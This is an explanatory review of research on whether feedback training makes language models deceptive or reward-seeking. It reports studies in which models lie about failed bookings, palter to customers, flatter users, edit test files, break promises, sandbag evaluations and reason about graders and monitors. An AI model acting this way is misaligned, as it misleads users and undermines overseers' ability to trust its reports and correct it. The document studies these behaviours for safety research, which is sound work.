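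The three found that the code cut each story to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They asked GPT-4o whether the cut stories still contained enough information to settle the questions. By its judgement, 88.6% of them did not in the training set, and 86.4% did not in the validation set. (GPT-4o could answer well over 90% of the questions from the full stories, so it was a reasonable judge of this.)

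The reward models received even less information, only the question, the two options and the model's argument, with no part of the story. Without the story, a reward model has no way to check whether a quotation is real. It can only score how plausible the argument sounds, so a policy that usually can't work out the answer can only improve its score by sounding more plausible.

Fluri, Chandna and Carroll then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, which required a newer model, Llama 3.1, that can read longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's prompt to resemble one from earlier research on debate. The new prompt explained how to treat verified and unverified quotations. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. In the original setup, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

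This is a substantial reversal, but it covers only one of the three settings. No people judged the new outputs, so the repaired model might have become more convincing when wrong, as well as right more often. The researchers also changed several things at once, partly because each run took eight high-end processors about three days.

They ran one ablation, an experiment that undoes a single change to see what it contributed. They kept the new model and prompts but went back to shortening the policy's stories and hiding them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so having the full story accounts for most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the shortened stories alone don't explain the original decline. Either the newer model or the new prompts removed that decline, but the ablation kept both, so it's unclear which.

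Fluri, Chandna and Carroll defined reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls, so they concluded that it had disappeared even in the ablation. Wen and colleagues' main claim does not require accuracy to fall. They reported that approval rose while correctness stayed roughly flat. A model that remains near chance could still be learning to argue more persuasively, but only human evaluators could settle whether it was.

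The original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They said they had not prompted or trained the model to deceive anyone, or explicitly rewarded deception. They also said that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short, and that smaller companies may not be able to afford anything else. They said they had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model because real evaluators can't check a long article in a limited time. They suggested that whether an experiment induces bad behaviour intentionally is a matter of degree.

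The point about limited time has some merit. Few people could read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, and the evaluators in the study clearly struggled. But a hurried reader can still look up a quotation, which a reward model can't do without the story. The debate research that the team cited as a precedent also gave judges other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The team also presented its setup as standard. An appendix table lists the reward models' inputs without the story, but it leaves the story out of the policy's inputs too, so readers had little reason to notice that the reward models lacked it.

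The human measurements still stand, but they support a narrower conclusion, that training against a judge who cannot check the facts can produce wrong answers that persuade people who could, in principle, check them. This is useful to know for tasks where nobody has the relevant evidence. It is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, because a developer training a model to answer questions about a document can show the document to the reward model.

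The programming result is more reliable. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But Fluri, Chandna and Carroll said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The two-test reward also resembled what reviewers do. The remaining weakness is that the evidence comes from ten reviewers and one small model.

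### When users give the ratings

The critics accepted that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but argued that the better evidence comes from training on ratings by users. Carroll had co-led an earlier study of this kind, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which trained models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The study started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and repeatedly collected conversations, rated them and trained on the ratings. Another language model played the users.

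In some conversations, the user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the tool and tends to give a bad rating if the assistant mentions an error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In simulated therapy sessions, where users rewarded support for whatever they wanted to do, it learned to encourage drug use and violence. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions, and to play down the risks when users were unsure whether to try something harmful. Williams and colleagues call the feedback in that last case unrealistic.

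These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. The argument that training in small steps keeps models honest assumes that evaluators will punish clumsy early attempts at deception, but the simulated users mostly rewarded them, so training did not correct the deception.

Most real users would presumably not reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users vulnerable in this way. Each conversation included background on the user, and the vulnerable users' backgrounds hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users' harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the vulnerable users' backgrounds differed from other users' in ways other than gullibility.

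Paid annotation makes this kind of targeting much harder, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. Suppose 2% of raters approve only of encouragement and the other 98% only of caution. A model that can't tell the groups apart does best by always being cautious, which gets 98% approval. If the conversation reveals which group the rater belongs to, the model can get 100% by giving each group what it likes. The raters' preferences haven't changed, but the model can now learn to exploit a rare evaluator error.

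Users also aren't paid to check answers, and they often rate an answer before they find out whether it was any good. A user may give a thumbs up after being told a flight is confirmed, then discover at the airport that there is no ticket. When a model corrects a user's mistaken belief, that same user rates the correction, which Shapira and colleagues suspect makes sycophancy worse. Companies like these ratings because they are free and plentiful, and because satisfied users come back.

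Targeted behaviour is also hard to detect. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the scores on those tests but did little to reduce the behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped more. But in the booking task, with filtering, the assistant stopped lying and learned to steer people away from booking instead.

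When Williams and colleagues let the trained therapy model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. The model may have been rationalising behaviour that training had already reinforced, and written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer. So the written reasoning is weak evidence that the model was knowingly pursuing a good rating.

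All of these users were simulated, and the experimenters decided what they would reward. The study therefore shows what training does if some users give such ratings, but it doesn't measure how many real users do. Williams and colleagues cited the human study by Wen and colleagues as supporting evidence from real people, but that evidence is now weaker than it looked.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI accidentally tested this on real users. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

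OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

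OpenAI's automated evaluations before release looked good, but none of those used to decide whether to release a model tracked sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. The trial measured whether users liked the model, so, much like the new reward, it couldn't reveal that the model pleased them too much.

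This is the best evidence that optimising for users' approval can make a deployed model worse by its developer's own standards. It isn't a controlled experiment, since OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. It also concerns flattery and bad advice more than factual errors. OpenAI also said that user ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. The older reward signals had kept sycophancy at a level OpenAI was willing to release, so the outcome depended on how much weight the ratings got.

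### Knowing the answer and not giving it

A model that gives more false answers after training may no longer represent the truth internally, or it may still represent the truth but no longer report it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Machine Bullshit*. They took the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech made without regard for whether it is true.

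Their main experiment is set in a simulated shop. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a high-resolution screen, but can see only the price. The assistant's information may show that the cheapest product has the feature, show that it doesn't, or not cover the feature at all. Liang and colleagues compared small Llama models before and after training for users' immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B said that the product had the feature.

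| What the assistant knows | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The trained model was more accurate when the truth was good news. But if the three situations were equally common, the assistant's information would support a "yes" answer about 73% of the time before training and only about 39% afterwards. Meanwhile, the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

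To estimate what the model believed, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability $p$ that it gave to a statement being true. They compared this with $y$, which is 1 if the model told the customer that the statement was true and 0 if it said it was false. Their Bullshit Index is

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. An index near 0 means that claims closely follow beliefs, and an index near 1 means that they have almost nothing to do with each other. A consistent liar also scores near 0, because lying consistently requires keeping track of the truth. Training raised the index by 0.285. The model's beliefs had changed much less than its willingness to report them.

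This result is close to what the approval objective predicts, at least within the shop, but a tendency to say yes to customers would produce the same numbers. The measure of belief is also indirect, because the model may not use the probability it assigns to a multiple-choice option when it talks to a customer.

The model also did more paltering, which means saying things that are literally true in order to mislead. A salesman palters if he mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risk. Liang and colleagues estimated that the harm paltering did to customers' choices nearly doubled after training, while the harm from unsupported claims stayed about the same. Paltering was the most harmful kind of misleading language they measured, and someone who checks only whether each sentence is true would miss it.

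The shop is close to a worst case, because customers rate the assistant before they learn what they have bought. On two broader sets of prompts, training increased the same kinds of misleading language by only about 4% to 10%. A language model did the labelling for these two sets. Its labels agreed well with people's majority verdicts, but individuals often disagreed about what counted as misleading.

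*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) raises a different doubt, about the ratings themselves. Wu asked people to choose between texts and then secretly swapped some of their choices. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. In a separate test of best-of-n selection, corrupting half of the preference data left the selected answers no better than random ones, while the reward model's scores kept rising. If corruption means reversing labels, the poor answers are unsurprising, because reversing half of the labels at random leaves no information about what people prefer. The rising scores matter more to developers, who would see only those scores. The study doesn't test whether training makes models more convincing.

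### Where feedback has made models more truthful

The earliest large example, InstructGPT in 2022, suggests otherwise, since it invented facts less often than GPT-3 when working from a supplied text. Part of that gain may have come from the imitation stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. But it does show that the full process of human-feedback training can make a model more truthful.

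The repaired QuALITY experiment better isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Its reward model had learned from human preferences, and training against it raised accuracy by 23 points. Preference data can also favour the truth, as it did with Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers.

In InstructGPT's text-based tasks and in the repaired experiment, whoever judged the answer also had the text that could prove it wrong. The customers in the simulated shop and the travellers with failed bookings had nothing to check the answers against, and in those cases training rewarded false reassurance. But access to the evidence does not guarantee good judgement. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the whole passage and three minutes to use it, and they still accepted about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers.

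## Do trained models follow what the grader rewards or what developers intend?

Ordinary tests can't show whether a model is trying to satisfy its grader or to do what the developer intended, because both aims lead to the same output whenever the grader and the developer agree. A developer who notices a case where they disagree will usually fix the grader.

When what the grader rewards conflicts with what developers intend, a model that games its tests may be following the grader, or it may only be repeating a trick that earned reward before. An experimenter can find out which by changing what the model believes the grader rewards and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published an experiment of this kind in July 2026.

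### Planting a belief about the grader

The simplest way to change a model's belief about its grader is to describe the grader in the prompt. But the model may not believe the description, or it may recognise a test and respond to what it thinks the real evaluator wants. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that. Højmark and colleagues tried prompting on copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in training. They could detect a tendency to follow what the model believed the grader wanted, but the results were inconsistent on whether this tendency grew during training.

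They therefore used synthetic document finetuning, which plants a belief by training a model on invented documents written as if it were true. The documents imitate blog posts, memos, news articles and academic papers. One is a script for a screencast in which OpenAI's graders treat list comprehensions as a sign of expertise in Python programming. A list comprehension builds a list in a single line, where an explicit for-loop takes several. The team wrote the documents to describe what graders reward but never how models respond, because a model could simply imitate the response. The model learns the belief during training, so the test prompt doesn't need to mention a grader.

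The first version of the experiment failed because it planted only one preference at a time. The team had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European Union law that required list comprehensions. The model reasoned that leadership would want to comply with the law, so it used them. A model that tries to help users could similarly infer their preferences from a grader's.

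To block this inference, the final version plants two opposed preferences at once. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. Both copies then do the same programming tasks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, write the difference between them as

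$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is a feature such as using comprehensions, $G_f$ means that the grader prefers it, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that the opposing party prefers the alternative. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be zero for a model that ignored both parties and negative for one that followed users' preferences.

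The team measured three style choices that have no correct answer: whether code used comprehensions or loops, whether it used single or double quotation marks, and whether it caught errors or let the program fail. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, the invented EU law, which models had little reason to follow. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, half for each side.

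Most of the comparisons use log-odds because percentage-point differences can hide an effect when a rate is already close to 0% or 100%. On this scale, rises from 50% to 73% and from 90% to 96% are both about one unit.

### Testing the method on models with known targets

A gap in the grader's favour could come from the documents themselves, for example if the ones about graders were more memorable. So the team first finetuned gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to make three models whose targets they knew. For the grader-pleasing model, they placed gpt-oss-120b in a workspace where users, graders and leadership wanted incompatible things and told it to act for the grader. They kept the runs where it did, had its reasoning rewritten to present pleasing the grader as its own goal, and trained on the result. They made the user-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models the same way.

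On short Python tasks, the method identified all three targets. For instance, the grader-pleasing model had a gap of 81 points on comprehensions when the user opposed the grader. On three other sets of tasks, the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models also favoured their targets, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader.

The original gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader on all four sets, and training it to please users moved it towards users on every one. The method therefore seems better at detecting changes than at establishing which party a model ultimately favours, because any unfair advantage the documents give the grader should affect both models in a before-and-after comparison. This was still a fairly easy test of the method, since a modest amount of finetuning may have produced preferences that are shallower, and perhaps easier to detect, than those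 formed in a long training run.

To check how much the results vary by chance, the team also ran five repetitions of one setting on a smaller model. The final rates were within four points of one another, but any two repetitions shared more than 80% of their documents, so fully independent repetitions might vary more.

### Growth during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from a part of o3's training that used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities, before OpenAI had given it any safety training. For each checkpoint, they finetuned 36 copies, covering every pair of parties, every feature and both directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

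Averaged over all 14, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. So the late checkpoint had become more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to everything it read.

The growth was clear on the short Python tasks, but results were mixed on a set of ordinary programming exercises and on tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma. On the ethical dilemma tasks, the estimated probability that the grader's advantage over users had grown at all was only 17%.

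Later checkpoints might also be better at remembering the documents. When asked directly, all four checkpoints recalled the grader's preferences almost perfectly, but the late checkpoint brought them up more often while working. To control for this, the team looked only at answers whose written reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The average gap still grew, which is reassuring, but this result rests on very little data because the filter kept no more than 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on ten of the 14 sets.

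Models that are better at programming may also associate coding style more closely with graders than with users or company leaders. The models' reasoning almost never mentioned the other parties' preferences, which fits this explanation and reward-seeking equally well. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing whether models follow the grader or Python's official style guide when the two conflict, since the guide is just as closely tied to code, but they had not run that test. They argue that the association is unlikely to explain everything because the gap also grew on tasks about issues such as falsified reports and disabled monitors.

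### A promise that depends on the grader

A preference for single quotation marks is harmless, so the team also tested whether beliefs about the grader could affect honesty. In this test, the model needs a particular editing tool to finish some code, but a supervisor will grant the necessary access only if the model promises never to use that tool. The model can keep its promise and report that it couldn't do the task, or break the promise and finish.

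One copy of each checkpoint learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
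| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases, the late checkpoint did what it believed the grader wanted, which was the opposite of what it had learned its developers wanted. It already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the documents about completion did not make it dishonest. Most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which nearly eliminated the broken promises. A developer who tested only the copy with that belief would have seen a model that almost always kept its promise, and could not have told from the test that this depended on its belief about the grader.

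On a second task, the model faces bad consequences unless it files false regulatory reports. The difference between the two copies was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. But the documents described situations much like the first task, in which a constraint blocks the work. Each figure also comes from a single finetuned copy, so the exact size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

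In one transcript from the promise task, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that a grader would run unit tests, made the promise and used the tool anyway. The team chose this transcript because it was clear, so it doesn't indicate how often the model reasons this way.

### Models trained to exploit their graders

If reward hacking teaches a model to respond to graders' preferences in general, a model that learned to cheat on one kind of task should also respond to a grader's preferences about something unrelated. Redwood Research supplied two models for testing this, one based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It had trained both on programming tasks that counted as solved when the unit tests passed, and both had learned to edit the test files.

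Højmark and colleagues finetuned these models and the unmodified originals on the same documents. For comprehensions on short Python tasks, averaged over the three opponents, the gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points on gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 on Kimi K2.5. This agrees with the impression Redwood Research had separately formed that the gpt-oss-120b model learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly.

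The gpt-oss-120b result is better evidence of reward-seeking than the cheating itself, which could have been a habit. A model that had learned only to edit test files would have no reason to start writing comprehensions after learning that a grader likes them, and the documents never mentioned the tricks that the two models had learned. The result also suggests that training which rewards cheating can make a model more likely to follow graders' preferences in general, but the result on Kimi K2.5 was much weaker, so this may not hold for every model.

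In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues used synthetic documents to teach a model about biases in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited biases that it had only read about, so it could exploit an evaluator's mistake without having been rewarded for exploiting that particular mistake. Because the researchers deliberately trained the model to exploit biases, the experiment shows that a model can generalise in this way, but not that ordinary feedback produces such models.

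### How far these results reach

The graders in Højmark and colleagues' documents are automatic programs that score code. None of the experiments tested whether a model trained on people's ratings follows what it believes those people will approve. A test suite scores the same code the same way every time, so a model may gain more from predicting it than from predicting a varied group of raters, but people's tastes may be easier to learn from pretraining text. The study is therefore direct evidence about reinforcement learning with automatic graders but only indirect evidence about human feedback.

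The o3 checkpoints were also unreleased and had not yet been through safety training. Toy tests with stray hints about scoring suggest that this training made a difference. In one test, a user asked for an odd number, but a block of data after the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the late checkpoint answered 4. The late checkpoint followed such hints more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3, sometimes even after the experimenters wrote that doing so would be misaligned. But reward-seeking also appears in a released model, the original gpt-oss-120b, which had a 33-point gap in the grader's favour before Redwood Research trained it to cheat.

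The o3 results all come from one training run, mostly on short tasks. The experiments also don't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to another goal. They covered only a few parties whose wishes a model might follow, so a model that sides with graders over leadership might still give more weight to something else, such as OpenAI's published specification for how its models should behave.

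### What o3 wrote about its graders

An easier approach is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post published by OpenAI, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied this reasoning in the same part of o3's training. They use "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario it was given, by analogy with tabletop players who use knowledge from outside the game to decide what their characters do. On one programming task, for example, the model's reasoning covered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround for a requirement.

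Metagaming became more common during training, both on alignment tests and on hard engineering tasks. On the alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained it on tests of that kind. This share stayed at zero on the engineering tasks, so the model had not started to suspect an alignment test regardless of the task. It also searched its working environment for a grading program more often as training went on.

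Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, since metagaming rose steadily in the task about falsified reports while the reasoning stayed about the same length. Incentives did have an effect. In one test, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that a high score would prevent its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform. The model reasoned about the evaluation more often as training went on, but this didn't happen in a version where a low score would prevent deployment.

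Schoen and Nitishinskaya then compared the late checkpoint with the released o3, which had also been through safety training. The table gives the share of answers that contained metagaming.

| Task | Late checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting honestly on an impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Answering questions when a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Reporting measurements that exceed a limit | 54.9% | 2.7% |

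Misbehaviour rose or fell with metagaming in the last two tasks. The released model deliberately underperformed, or took some other misaligned action, in 10.8% of its answers to the questions, up from 1.7%. On the measurements, its rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

The last row looks like a success, and it may be one. Safety training could have taught the model to report measurements honestly because developers want honesty. It could also have taught the model that graders reward honest reports in this sort of situation, and to stop writing about graders. Both would produce fewer mentions of graders and better behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya wrote that they could not yet tell which had happened. They also warned that training a model directly against reasoning about graders may teach it to avoid detection. If it does, the absence of such reasoning from the transcripts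 would be weaker evidence that the model had stopped considering graders.

Metagaming and reward-seeking can also occur separately. A model may reason at length about what a grader rewards and then do something else, and a reward-seeking model may act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. In Højmark and colleagues' reward-seeking tests, the early and late checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at graders in 39% to 42%. The checkpoints barely differed on these measures, but changing what they believed revealed a large difference between them.

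Some unwritten reasoning can be detected in a network's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of that activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In a later model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suppressed an internal representation of the grader. This lowered the model's training reward and changed its behaviour, though mostly in style and presentation. The representation was also less active in ordinary use than in the relevant training tasks.

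### Habit or pursuit?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret transcripts like o3's. Critics object to the idea of reasoning "outside the scenario", because a model only ever receives text. If the text looks artificial, a capable reader will wonder who wrote it and why, and if the scenario is a test, a reader who suspects this is right. They think it is unreasonable to expect the model to guess which accurate thoughts the experimenters don't want it to have.

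Schoen and Nitishinskaya's claim is more modest than this criticism implies. They write that metagaming is not harmful in itself, and they found no transcripts in which o3 adopted a malicious persona. They worry about what good behaviour depends on. A model that follows a rule because a monitor may be watching loses that reason once it decides the monitor is off. The critics' point about accuracy doesn't address this worry, because the model could be right about the monitor.

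A second disagreement concerns what reinforcement learning has taught the models people use every day. Users complain that coding assistants are too quick to announce success. Critics of the reward-seeking account say this looks like a reflex, because an assistant will agree to stop when a user objects and then do it again. They argue that an assistant trying to please the user, or even to fool an undemanding judge, would adapt. They add that a model which always pursued reward would waste enormous effort on tactics that only work in training, and would be far less useful than current assistants. In the behavioral selection model, the kind of assistant these critics describe is called a kludge.

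The contrastive experiments answer part of this, because o3's training could not have given it a reflexive preference for whichever quotation marks the grader favoured in documents written afterwards. At least one prominent critic accepts that models adapt to what they believe graders want, so the remaining dispute is about how much of their ordinary behaviour this explains. A model might well pursue reward in tasks that resemble its training and rely on habit elsewhere. The uneven results across o3's coding tasks are consistent with that but don't establish it.

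The kind of grader may matter too. If a handful of unit tests determine the reward, a model can guess what they check and aim for that. But when a grader applies many varied criteria to realistic work, the model's best guess at how to earn reward may be to do the work well, so a reward-seeking model would behave much like a helpful one.

### When rewards contradict a trained character

Developers also try to give models values that hold regardless of what a grader rewards. In character training, they write a constitution describing how the model should behave and train the model to follow it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested what happens to those values when later training rewards violating them.

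They began with gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b, and wrote a constitution of five rules. Three required the model to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two required it to prefer certain cheeses and to prefer America. The team included these because gpt-oss-20b had neither preference before training, so they were easy to track. The team trained the model on synthetic documents about the rules, then on example answers, then by reinforcement learning, with another model judging whether each answer followed the constitution. Afterwards the models almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies, and refused harmful requests even when disguised as mathematics problems.

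The next stage of training rewarded full answers to harmful requests in that disguise but still penalised answers to the same requests in plain form. Khursheed and colleagues then tested the models on disguised requests they had not trained on. Without character training, gpt-oss-20b's rate of seriously harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% after 60 steps. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then and had roughly caught up after 120 steps.

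Rewarding adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change further, but harmful answers still reached 65% by step 120. A model whose constitution left out the rule against harm resisted the change about as well as one that had it, so that rule did not cause the delay. Showing the trained models the constitution again did not restore their refusals.

A second experiment rewarded cheating on programming tasks, and the character-trained models again learned to cheat. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution during this training did not reduce the cheating. Some effects of the earlier training lasted, since the character-trained models still gamed the scoring less often than gpt-oss-20b on single-answer tasks unlike the programming ones. It made little difference whether the constitution gave reasons for its rules.

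These results fit the theorem that when a model can learn an evaluator's mistakes, the best-scoring policy is dishonest, because a sufficiently rewarded exception overrode a rule the model had learned. They do not show that the models were seeking reward. Updates that strengthen harmful answers to mathematics problems would have this effect even on a model that did not know a grader existed, and Khursheed and colleagues did not vary what the models believed about the grader. They also used one small model and rewarded the bad behaviour directly, whereas a flawed grader in normal training would reward it only some of the time.

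The models' written reasoning changed. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules didn't cover the request. One decided it could help with a shiv, an improvised knife, because it was "just a small weapon". After the same training, gpt-oss-20b argued like this before only 34% of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as an ordinary optimisation problem. The difference bears on the dispute about o3, because a reader looking for mentions of a grader in the character-trained models' reasoning would find what looks like an attempt to apply the rules. Automatic monitors also caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheating on programming tasks than of gpt-oss-20b's.

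## Does training on answers people can check carry over to answers they cannot?

Developers can reward true answers only on questions they can check, and they hope the model will also be truthful about everything else it knows. Friedl and colleagues proved that even flawless feedback in training does not guarantee this, but their proof doesn't show what real models usually do. In 2021, Paul Christiano proposed experiments to find out, in a post called *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*.

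### Holding out one kind of question

Christiano's example starts with a language model trained on a lot of English and French text but without a large collection of translations. It has learned a lot about French, which it uses to predict French text, and it can write in English. Developers want it to answer questions in English about French sentences. Suppose they can check its answers about grammar in a textbook and about word meanings in a dictionary, but can't check its answers about tone, such as whether a writer sounds angry or sad. They train it on grammar and definitions, then ask it about tone. Bilingual speakers, who did not help with the tone questions during training, grade the answers.

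| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses this knowledge to predict text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training rewards plausible answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training rewards accurate answers | Yes | Yes | No |

A model often fails on a new kind of question because it lacks the ability to answer. Here, though, the model already uses tone to predict the next word, so a wrong answer about tone would suggest that it had learned to report the information it has about grammar and definitions, but had not learned to report its information in general.

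Christiano guessed that training on only two categories would not be enough, so the table includes a row for plausible answers. Someone who knows no French can still see that "*en colère* means 'angry'" doesn't answer a question about whether the writer is angry or sad. Penalising such replies leaves models that either tell the truth about tone or invent convincing answers. Developers could rule out more models by asking about the same phrase in several contexts and penalising inconsistent answers.

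A commenter on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* put the chance of a negative result above 80%, arguing that rewarding plausibility tends to produce plausible but wrong answers and that policies with every degree of inaccuracy would pass the checks. Christiano replied that staying coherent under increasingly strict checks takes a lot of work and requires understanding what the words mean to people, so telling the truth might be the easiest way to pass.

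He wanted only three to five categories, although models usually generalise better from many, because developers will face few fundamentally new kinds of question. There are four kinds: those people answer quickly, those that need careful thought, those where only a very thorough analysis catches the mistakes, and those people never get right. A model has to generalise to the last kind after training on the other three.

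Christiano did not expect a model like GPT-3 to tell people what they want to hear, and thought any failure would have more mundane causes. If it did invent convincing claims about tone, that would be a serious problem for optimists. They could not reply that smarter models will do better, because the test uses only knowledge the model already has. If the model answered honestly, pessimists should worry less, and the approval objective would become the main remaining reason for doubt. He put the chance of a strong positive result at perhaps 50%. He and the sceptical reader agreed that a negative result would count against relying on generalisation, but not against using AI systems to help people check more answers.

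Christiano himself pointed out a flaw in the French example. Honest explanations of French sentences, unlike fluent inventions, resemble text in the model's pretraining data. Pretraining could therefore favour honesty about French but not about subjects that no human understands. He suggested repeating the test with a system that plays StarCraft and has to explain the game without having been trained on any text about it.

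### A weak model as the teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested a related question on a large scale in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small language model in place of the human evaluator. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. This training rewarded the large model for matching the small model's labels, including the wrong ones. If the large model still gave better answers than the small one, it must have drawn on what it had learned in pretraining.

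In Christiano's design, developers give correct feedback on some questions and cannot check accuracy on others, whereas Burns and colleagues' teacher labels every question and gets some wrong.

To measure success, they also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling for what it can do. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

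If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 12 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 0.6. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

A student can reach a PGR of 0.6 while copying many of its teacher's mistakes. If the teacher answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, the student might agree with 54 of those right answers and repeat 22 of the 40 wrong ones. It would then score 72, from the 54 right answers it shares with the teacher and the 18 mistakes it avoids. It would also agree with the teacher on 76 questions, although the teacher is right on only 60. Burns and colleagues often found agreement noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, which they took as a sign that students were imitating errors.

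The students came from the GPT-4 family of models, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest teachers, and above 40% for some students only slightly larger than their teacher |
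| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Students beat their teachers in nearly every case. Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language benchmarks but less of it on chess.

Reward modelling matters most here because it is a stage of human-feedback training. In this task, the student learned from a weaker model's guesses to predict which of several ChatGPT answers people preferred. If evaluators are to a future model what the weak teacher was to this student, the reward model will inherit most of their limitations. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably work poorly for models that surpass people.

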